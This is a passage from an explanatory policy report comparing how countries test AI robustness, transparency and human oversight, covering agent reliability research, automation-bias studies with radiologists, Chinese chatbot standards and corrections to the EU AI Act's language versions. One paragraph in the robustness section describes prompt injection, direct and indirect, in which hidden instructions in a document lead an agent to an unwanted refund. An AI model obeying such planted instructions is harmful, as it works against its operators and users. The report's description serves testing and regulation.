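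Tamponi and colleagues think that general standards will always leave providers too much choice. They want a common standard for principles and terms, more detailed standards that list the relevant disturbances for each field, and a repository where providers can propose new tests. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general standards, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. The detailed approach looks better for mutual recognition, since two countries that used the same list for skin programs could compare L(D) directly. But it would require many more documents from committees that are already late.

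### From classifiers to agents

A language model can face the same three groups of disturbances, but they are harder to measure. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", which changes two of the three words but barely changes the meaning. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a booking database, must also handle tools that time out or return dates in a new format.

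In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The team then tried five rewordings of each task, which included typing errors and abbreviations. They also injected tool faults with a probability of 20% and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

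Their robustness score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. Most models scored close to 1 on tool faults and format changes, though the team warns that it tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Scores differed much more between models under rewording. Many models remained sensitive to it, and the latest ones were generally only modestly better.

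Measuring robustness as a ratio or as a difference can produce opposite verdicts. If one agent's success rate falls from 50% to 45% when users reword their requests, and another's falls from 90% to 81%, both score 0.90 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure, which is a ratio. If the limit is instead a drop of 5 percentage points, only the first agent passes, although the second succeeds more often.

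An agent's results can also vary when the test stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents capable of solving a task often fail to do so consistently, even with the setting for random variation at zero where the model allowed it. An agent that fails on a reworded request might also have failed on a second attempt at the original, so a tester needs repeated runs before attributing the failure to the wording. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. With one run of each of the 26 airline tasks, each task is worth 3.8 points, so a 5-point limit would allow an agent to lose one task but not two.

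The experiment excluded attacks, so its "robustness" is close to that of Article 15(4). For language models the best-known attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the model instructions that work against its intended use. The CEN-CENELEC draft distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker gives the instructions to the system, from indirect injection, where the system later reads them in a document or web page. The ISO/IEC draft measures resistance to attack as the rate of misclassification under a fixed maximum change to the input. This measure works for pixels, but a hidden instruction can be a paragraph long and may cause an unwanted refund rather than a misclassification. The formula for L(D) still applies if P is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule, but the tester has to describe the attack in words because its size is a poor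 description of it.

### What the test report has to state

European buyers should already get part of this information. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists, among the Act's duties, information in the instructions for use about robustness and cybersecurity, including metrics and their limitations. A foreign authority that wants to reach its own verdict needs more detail:

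- The exact version of the system, with its hardware and any backup or hand-over arrangements. The ISO/IEC draft warns that moving a neural network to different hardware can affect its robustness.
- The intended conditions of use, such as the cameras and the mix of patients, and how the test data compares with them.
- The performance measure and the baseline, with separate counts for each group of people and each kind of error.
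- Every disturbance and its strength, with the reasons for the selection.
- For attacks, what the attacker knew and could change, and how many attempts the tester made.
- The behaviour that counts as robust, such as an unchanged answer or a referral to a doctor.
- The limit, the date when the provider set it, and any earlier tests that the system failed.
- The number of runs and the raw results, so that another authority can calculate either a difference or a ratio.

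The test report should also explain what the tester left out. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, allows developers of a track detector to argue that attacks aren't relevant to its use. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application has to approve the argument. Leaving out attacks this way is reasonable for some systems, but a foreign authority may face different attackers, and it can't judge the argument unless the report includes it.

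With such a report for the skin program, country B could apply its own limit to A's counts and reweight them to match its own patients. If A's laboratory had never tested the program against attacks, B could commission that test and reuse A's other results.

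## Do transparency and human oversight name the same duties everywhere?

A detailed test report helps a foreign authority only if the developer has to hand it over. That depends on transparency rules, and lawmakers use "transparency" for at least four duties, each with a different recipient. Suppose the employer that built the hiring program starts selling it to a bank:

- The bank's recruiters need to know what a score means and when it is unreliable. Under the AI Act the bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.
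- Applicants may want to know that a program is scoring them at all.
- A regulator wants the test records and the design documents.
- An applicant whom the bank turns down wants to know why.

Meeting one of these duties doesn't satisfy the others. A notice on a bank's website that it screens applications with AI doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. A 300-page technical file is little use to a recruiter who has 40 applications to read in a morning.

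ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) defines transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Stakeholders can be customers, users, regulators or society at large, so two countries can share this definition and still disagree about which stakeholders a company has to inform.

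### The four duties in the AI Act

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Providers meet this requirement mainly through the instructions for use, which describe the system's accuracy, known limitations and human oversight measures. Like the other high-risk duties, it starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Whether a provider has met this duty depends partly on the customer, because instructions that suit a hospital with its own statisticians may be unclear to a three-person recruitment agency.

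Article 50 requires notice to the public, whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Article 50 does not cover the quality of a system's output, so a chatbot that gives bad advice complies as long as users know it is a chatbot.

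Companies preparing for the August date had to work from unfinished guidance. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in every language version, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that a voluntary code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated content.

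Disclosure to a regulator works through documents that the public may never see. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes how the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models divides one set of documentation between several readers. A company that signs the code keeps every version for ten years after the model goes on the market. It gives the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and gives companies that build on the model the information they need within 14 days of a request. It must publish a summary of the training content, but the public may get only a summary of the rest, or nothing. A company can therefore follow the code while being very transparent to the AI Office and quite opaque to everyone else.

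Article 86 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision that affects them badly enough. The right covers most kinds of listed system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so an applicant rejected by a bank asks the bank, not the company that built the system. EU data protection law contains a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling of 2025.

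### Transparency in other frameworks

| | Information for deployers | Notice to the public | Disclosure to a regulator | Explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 13 | Article 50 | Technical documentation | Article 86 |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | None | Recommended, under other names |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Lists possible contents | Lists possible contents | Lists possible contents | Not its main subject |
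| SB 53 | Some, in published model reports | Published reports about models and safety plans | Incident reports and risk summaries | None |
| Chinese rules | Limited | Labels on AI content, notice of recommendation algorithms | Filing of certain algorithms | For automated decisions with a major effect |

NIST defines transparency as how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. It treats the reasons for an output separately, under "explainability" (how the system reached the output) and "interpretability" (what the output means in context). An American company could therefore truthfully report good transparency for a system that can't explain any of its decisions, and a European reader might assume that the report covered explanations too.

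ISO/IEC 12792 provides a vocabulary for disclosures but does not require anyone to make them. It sorts information into four levels. The context level includes labour practices and environmental effects, and the system level includes intended purposes and uses the developer rules out. The model level includes technical choices such as hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. The dataset level covers where the data came from and its known biases. A company could describe its datasets correctly in ISO terms and still leave out how to read the program's scores, which is what the bank's recruiters most need to know.

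The taxonomy, which ISO/IEC prepared with the European committee that writes the AI Act standards, is intended partly as a basis for regional standards. The European draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is to contain requirements as well as terms. To support Article 13, the requirements will have to specify which items a provider must disclose to a deployer. The draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so it is unlikely to help the bank much with its own duty to explain a rejection.

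California has two laws with "transparency" in their titles, and their duties hardly overlap. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, requires large providers of generative AI to mark images, video and audio. SB 942 is much closer to Article 50 of the EU AI Act than SB 53 is, but the European marking duty also covers text.

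China spreads the duties over several instruments, and Kyrychenko and colleagues include five Chinese texts in their analysis. The rules on algorithmic recommendation require services to tell users that they use such algorithms and to publish the basic principles. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also file information about the algorithm with the authorities, including a self-assessment. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file metadata. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. A Chinese transparency file may therefore contain more than a Californian one, but a foreign authority would still have to request each part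 by describing what it contains.

### Which transparency evidence can a second country use?

A second country can reuse most of the facts in a set of instructions, such as the hiring program's error counts, but not the evidence that recruiters understand the instructions. Suppose 46 of 50 recruiters in Toronto correctly explain that a score of 70 is a ranking and not a 70% chance of doing the job well. Seoul would still have to repeat this test with the Korean instructions and Korean recruiters.

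Test results for marks on synthetic content are probably the easiest for another country to recognise, because a laboratory can test the marks without knowing anything about the audience. If a detector still finds the mark in 960 of 1,000 images after cropping and compression, another country can compare that 96% with its own threshold. It would also need to check which types of content were tested, since a laboratory working only to SB 942 would have no reason to test text, and whether its own law requires a machine-readable mark, a label for people, or both.

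A certificate that a developer has disclosed everything to country A's regulator is of little use to country B, because B's regulator still can't read what was disclosed. B needs the documents themselves, or an agreement with A on sharing confidential ones. The published version may not be enough, since SB 53, for example, allows developers to redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety.

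A country can accept evidence that a program's explanations are accurate, but it can't accept the explanations themselves in advance, because each one concerns a particular person. Suppose the hiring program attributes 500 rejections to a missing driving licence. When a tester adds a licence to each application and reruns the program, 430 applicants get through. In the other 70 cases, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Country B could reuse this 86% result, but its own courts and authorities would decide whether "no driving licence" was a sufficient explanation for the person who asked.

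### What an overseer must be able to do

Human oversight depends on some of this information. For example, a recruiter can't sensibly overrule a score that she doesn't understand. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu links the instructions for use to the oversight measures, including those that help deployers interpret outputs.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The full text, in AESIA's guide to human oversight, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

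- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The bank's recruiters would need to know that the program has trouble with older applicants, and to notice if that gets worse.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced.
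- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An assessor can test a stop button by pressing it. For the hiring program, a safe halt means little more than leaving applications in a queue. AESIA also uses the example of a smart insulin pump, where a sudden stop could harm the patient, so the provider has to work out what counts as a safe stop. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to inspect, because a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't make anyone heed it.

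Article 14 covers the oversight that a system's design makes possible, and the rest is up to the deployer. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) likewise separates the design and information duties of providers from the operational duties of deployers. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a manager criticises recruiters every time they overrule the program, they will soon stop doing so, even though the override button still works.

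For most systems, the Act doesn't set the number of overseers. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Approval, monitoring and accountability

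"Human oversight" can mean at least three different jobs. One is to approve each output before it takes effect. Another is to monitor the system as it runs and stop it when something goes wrong. The third is to be accountable for the results afterwards, perhaps without having seen any individual output.

The amount of work that human oversight takes varies widely. If a recruiter spends two minutes checking each application, 10,000 applications take about 48 seven-hour days. One person could monitor the same program with a dashboard and an alarm, but would miss errors that don't trigger the alarm. An accountable director might spend an hour a month on it. AESIA says that involving a human in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but that weaker oversight calls for more checks and stricter governance.

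European policy has used the term "human oversight" broadly for years. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces it through the Commission's earlier papers. In the 2020 White Paper, it included prior approval, later human review, and live monitoring with the power to switch the system off. It also included built-in limits, such as a program that hands a decision to a person under certain conditions. A 2021 document was stricter for law enforcement, migration and asylum, where AI was never to be the sole decision-maker. These were policy papers, and the final Act adopted a flexible rule that oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

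The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 turns this flexibility into categories. According to DIN, it was open for public comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Its DIN table of contents lists three kinds of measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before use appears in a separate clause on remote biometric identification, which covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches. Retrospective review also differs from accountability, because a junior employee can check last month's rejections without being accountable for them.

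The draft also has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. These are practical answers to what Kyrychenko and colleagues call the "human oversight paradox", the conflict between a duty of human control and systems that companies buy because they work by themselves. When a payment system blocks fraud in milliseconds, a clerk can't intervene first but can still reverse a wrongly blocked payment. That may be good enough when the payment is for a restaurant bill, but much worse when it is for emergency surgery.

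The number of the draft standard on human oversight has changed, as it did for robustness. AESIA in December 2025 and VDE in February 2026 both listed the draft as prEN 18229-1, which is now the number of a draft on logging.

ISO/IEC's own draft, 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a ballot in November 2025. It equates human oversight with "human control and monitoring of AI systems". It builds on an earlier specification on controllability, ISO/IEC (2024), which covers moving a system from one state to another and the side effects of doing so. This engineering approach suits the insulin pump and its stop function better than it suits a bank director who has to answer for discriminatory rejections. The draft is also guidance, so an organisation that follows it has not thereby passed a test.

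NIST's framework treats oversight largely as a matter of organisation. Companies should define who does what when people and AI work together, and define, assess and document their oversight processes. NIST accepts arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous, so a company could have people approve the outputs of one product and make them accountable for those of another. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk list. Article 34 requires companies to have people manage and supervise these systems, but the Act itself does not specify whether those people must approve each output. The article also requires companies to document the measures that keep the systems safe and reliable.

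In SB 53, "meaningful human oversight" is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk and does not require any employer to appoint an overseer.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Experiments with doctors suggest that a person who approves every AI output does not reliably catch the mistakes, and that a regulator therefore cannot certify oversight just by checking the interface and the job description.

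In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, but for only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists could overrule the suggestions, which is the ability that Article 14 requires.

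Training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for one group the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that received the ordinary advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

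Both studies are small, and their planted errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Reviewers might notice rarer errors more easily, or they might check less carefully because errors are rare. We also can't assume that the percentages for radiologists apply to recruiters. But the studies show that a qualified person with full power to overrule a system may often fail to do so when the system is wrong.

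A reviewer can also make a good system worse by overruling correct outputs. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *k* the share of those right answers that the reviewer keeps, and *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The accuracy after review is:

*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 46% of its errors, as the most experienced radiologists did. If the reviewer keeps 99% of the right answers, accuracy rises to 93.7%. If the reviewer keeps only 82%, as those radiologists did, accuracy falls to 78.4%. The calculation is rough, because people may behave differently with a system that errs less often than the one in the experiment. But the interface and the override button are the same in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at those would give both the same verdict.

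Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission's expert group on AI thought intensive testing could compensate for weaker human oversight. A regulator should be much more cautious about the reverse argument, that a poorly tested system is acceptable because a person reviews its outputs.

### Which oversight evidence can a second country use?

Tests of the controls carry over well. If a laboratory in A shows that the stop function halts the program within two seconds and that a reversed rejection goes back into the queue, B can reuse the results for the same version and configuration. B would only need to decide whether two seconds is fast enough for its own uses. Such tests cover much of what Article 14 requires of providers, and a certificate could reasonably include their results.

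How well overseers perform depends on who they are, their workload and the language they are reading. The draft prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias, and AESIA's guide includes a "forced error" among its measures. One way to test for this bias is to mix known errors into ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. B can adopt A's test method and even A's planted errors, after checking that they make sense under its own employment law. It shouldn't adopt A's catch rate without good evidence that its own reviewers work under similar conditions. If the bank later halves the time its recruiters have for each application, even the catch rate it measured for them earlier is out of date.

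Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. If the bank's recruiters catch 15 out of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. If they catch 150 out of 200, the rate is the same but the margin shrinks to about 6 points. The bank should also count how often recruiters overrule correct outputs, since a recruiter who rejects everything the program suggests will catch every error.

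Records from daily use are useful but ambiguous. If recruiters overrule the program in 2% of cases, the program may be very good, or the recruiters may be approving its recommendations without reading them. The planted errors and the time spent on each case help to distinguish these explanations. For remote biometric identification, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) includes records of the people involved in the review. A foreign authority could use similar logs to check whether two people confirmed each match, if privacy law lets the deployer share them.

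Accountability is the hardest part to accept from abroad. A manager in Seoul who is responsible for a system under Korean law is not automatically answerable to a French authority or to an applicant in Lyon. France can accept Korean documents about how the company organises supervision, but it still needs someone who is subject to French law.

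## What does "safety" cover in the United States, Britain and China?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English speakers usually separate. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), safety means preventing harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. Aviation safety deals with worn engine parts, for example, and airport security with hijackers.

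Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they don't all choose the same one. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which covers generative AI services, gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. But it calls the section on keeping training computers separate from those that serve the public "Model Environment Security" in the requirements and "Model Environment Safety" in the assessment methods.

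Much of the standard's testing is about what a chatbot tells its users, although a foreign regulator who saw only the word "security" might expect tests against hackers. The standard does include some of these, such as checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitoring for malicious inputs.

### The 31 risks in a Chinese test

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing procedure. One appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Another recommends testing with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

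| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 400 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy |
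| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the other 870 or more questions. In a bank of 2,000, anywhere from 20% to 63.5% of the questions could concern socialist core values, so two chatbots could both pass after taking quite different tests.

The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the chatbot's answers by hand, then tests at least 1,000 with software. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. As with the skin program, a pooled score can hide a serious failure in a small group. If the bank has 20 questions about endangering someone's health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to all ten would lose only one percentage point. A British hospital would therefore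 need the number of failures for that risk as well as the certificate.

A separate test measures refusals. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and at most 5% of the questions it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

American and British evaluators would agree that dangerous medical advice is a safety problem. But they would usually treat copyright and trade secrets as matters of legal compliance, and they wouldn't call an answer unsafe because it harmed China's national image. Refusing to discuss subjects that could harm that image could help a chatbot in China but count against it in the United States. A July 2025 order bars the US federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according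 to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The Chinese test also leaves out much of what American and British government institutes look for. Its 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although a model could still fail for producing bomb-making instructions, which would count as illegal content. CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

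### A broader list in Framework 2.0

Weapons and loss of control do appear in another Chinese document about *anquan*, a framework published by TC260, the committee behind GB/T 45654-2025. The official English translation of the first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), refers to "AI safety risks" and, a few lines later, to "sustainable security". TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

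Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends keeping related sensitive material out of training data. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. It also discusses falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and flaws that spread from an openly released model to the products built on it. Many American and British evaluators would treat weapons and loss of control as safety problems, but would consider unemployment a matter for economists.

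China's framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. But they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States does with NIST's. The first version led to a draft plan for standards within four months, and rules on labelling AI content were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared. Version 2.0 proposes grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for this grading.

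Observers disagree about how much closer this brings China to other countries. An expert quoted by China Daily, a state newspaper, said that version 2.0 aligns China further with international norms. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published two months before that version, argued that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The new material on weapons and human control supports the first view, but the 31 risks in the test support the second. Although the framework covers weapons, a foreign regulator shouldn't assume that a chatbot tested under GB/T 45654-2025 has passed a weapons test.

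### What a comparison of 44 documents found

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of American and Chinese vocabulary. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed, using a modified version of AGORA's categories. Two co-authors then separately rated the agreement on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

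| Overlap | Meaning | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Limited transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with important differences | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, watermarking, licensing or registration |
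| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, limits on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

The ratings for transparency are the most useful for mutual recognition. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap in how the two countries understand poor transparency as a risk, but weak overlap on disclosure as a way to govern AI. Officials can agree that users know too little about a system but disagree about what its developer must disclose.

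Evaluations received a moderate rating because the United States and China both want standardised tests before and after release but test for different things. For example, the 2024 safety benchmark from the government-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology puts hazardous chemicals under "content security", near gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for assessing how much AI adds to the help people can already find online.

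The same chatbot can pass under one approach and fail under the other. Suppose it refuses 49 of 50 questions about toxic chemicals, or 98%, and comfortably passes a content test, but still answers innocent-sounding questions about equipment and temperatures. If 18 of 40 volunteers write a workable plan with the chatbot and only 10 of 40 do so with an ordinary search engine, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 25% to 45%, which would alarm an evaluator using the American approach. Conversely, a chatbot that recited passages from a school textbook might fail the content test but give no more help than a library.

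The United States and China also differ over which systems to test and who should test them. In the American documents, adversarial testing is mainly for powerful general-purpose models, while China's requirements apply to AI systems of all kinds. The American documents favour outside auditors, whereas an Alibaba white paper treats them as an option for companies that can't do the work themselves.

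Some of these ratings are probably out of date. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and President Trump has since rescinded the most prominent of these documents, Biden's order. China's standard also changed during the study, when TC260 removed a reference to AI-made chemical and biological weapons from a later draft. The researchers left out general laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law, which may partly explain the weak rating for privacy. They also didn't calculate how often different readers would assign a passage to the same category, so it is hard to know how much the ratings depend on who made them.

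A larger limit for mutual recognition is that Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents rather than verdicts, so even a strong rating doesn't mean that two laboratories would pass the same system. The study makes the modest and sensible recommendation of technical talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products, and separate government talks on capabilities that affect national security.

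### Changes of name and changes of test in English

Terms can also change within one language. The American and British governments have both renamed their AI testing institutes since 2025, but a renamed institute may still run the same tests.

| Change | New name? | New tests? |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Yes | No |
| British institute, February 2025 | Yes | Partly |
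| US institute, June 2025 | Yes | Partly |
| Planned cuts to NIST's framework | No | Possibly |
| US order on frontier models, June 2026 | No | Yes |

The clearest example of a change in name only is Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition includes the hospital's rota-planning program, which a federal report would now call "Super Intelligence".

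Trump's rebranding of AI as "superintelligence" could confuse foreign readers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that AI companies use the word for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. Federal agencies are also inconsistent. In a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence", Giella found that half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". NIST is updating its communications, and Wiley Rein warns of problems if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. A crosswalk can match the two terms with one extra line, as long as they keep the same definition.

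They may not keep it for long. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates that the draft was due on 28 November. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems could drop out of federal AI programmes without changing how they work.

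In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy called this a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". But the institute continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, as it had under the old name. A foreign regulator could compare the results of those tests from before and after the change, but it shouldn't assume that a model is fair because the institute reports nothing about bias.

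The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for backdoors. Siddiqui and colleagues had already noticed the Trump administration avoiding the word "safety". But the administration's wording is a poor guide to what it wants checked. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

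Once NIST removes misinformation from its framework, an assessor who uses it as a checklist might stop testing chatbots for false claims about elections, but the report would still cite the same framework. A foreign authority should therefore ask which edition the assessor used and which harms the tests covered.

Regulators abroad may also be unable to see a change in testing. Under the order of June 2026, American agencies are to develop a secret benchmark that determines which models count as "frontier". The National Security Agency will run it on new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training models to do well on them. But a regulator in London or Beijing that learns only that a model is "frontier" can't tell which abilities put it in that category, and would have to run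 its own tests.

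## Do the 24 language versions of the EU AI Act agree?

The EU AI Act exists in 24 languages, and all 24 versions are equally authentic, meaning that each has the same legal force. An assessor in Prague who works from the Czech text is reading the law itself, as is one in Dublin who works from the English. Differences between the versions are harder to notice than a change within English, such as an institute's switch from "safety" to "security", because few people read the same law in two languages.

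The versions agree on most things. But since the EU published the Act in July 2024, its lawyers have found mistakes in at least 11 versions. Many were trivial, but others reversed a definition or gave a duty to the wrong company. Two careful assessors reading different versions could therefore have reached different verdicts on the same system.

### How the EU corrects a law

EU institutions can fix an obvious mistake in a published law by issuing a corrigendum, which replaces the faulty passage. *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), a Council of the European Union draft of 17 September 2025, corrects the Spanish, German, French, Irish, Lithuanian, Hungarian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish versions of the Act. Member states had eight days to comment on it. The Council circulated a second draft, for Dutch and Slovenian, on 12 December and allowed three days for comments. A draft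 of 16 March 2026 corrects the Czech version, and another of 17 April 2026 fixes numbering errors in the Spanish and Dutch versions. None of the four drafts changes the English text.

A draft correction has no legal effect until the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The German correction, *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), and the Spanish one, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, both appeared there on 9 October 2025. They have the same publication number, so the corrections for the other seven languages in that batch probably appeared with them. A second Spanish correction, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), followed on 4 May 2026. The drafts alone are not evidence that the Dutch and Czech changes, or the December changes to the Slovenian text, were published, so anyone who relies on those passages should check the Official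 Journal.

The Council calls all of these errors obvious and doesn't rank them. The table sorts the main ones by their effect, though a few could go in more than one group.

| Kind of error | Version and place | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
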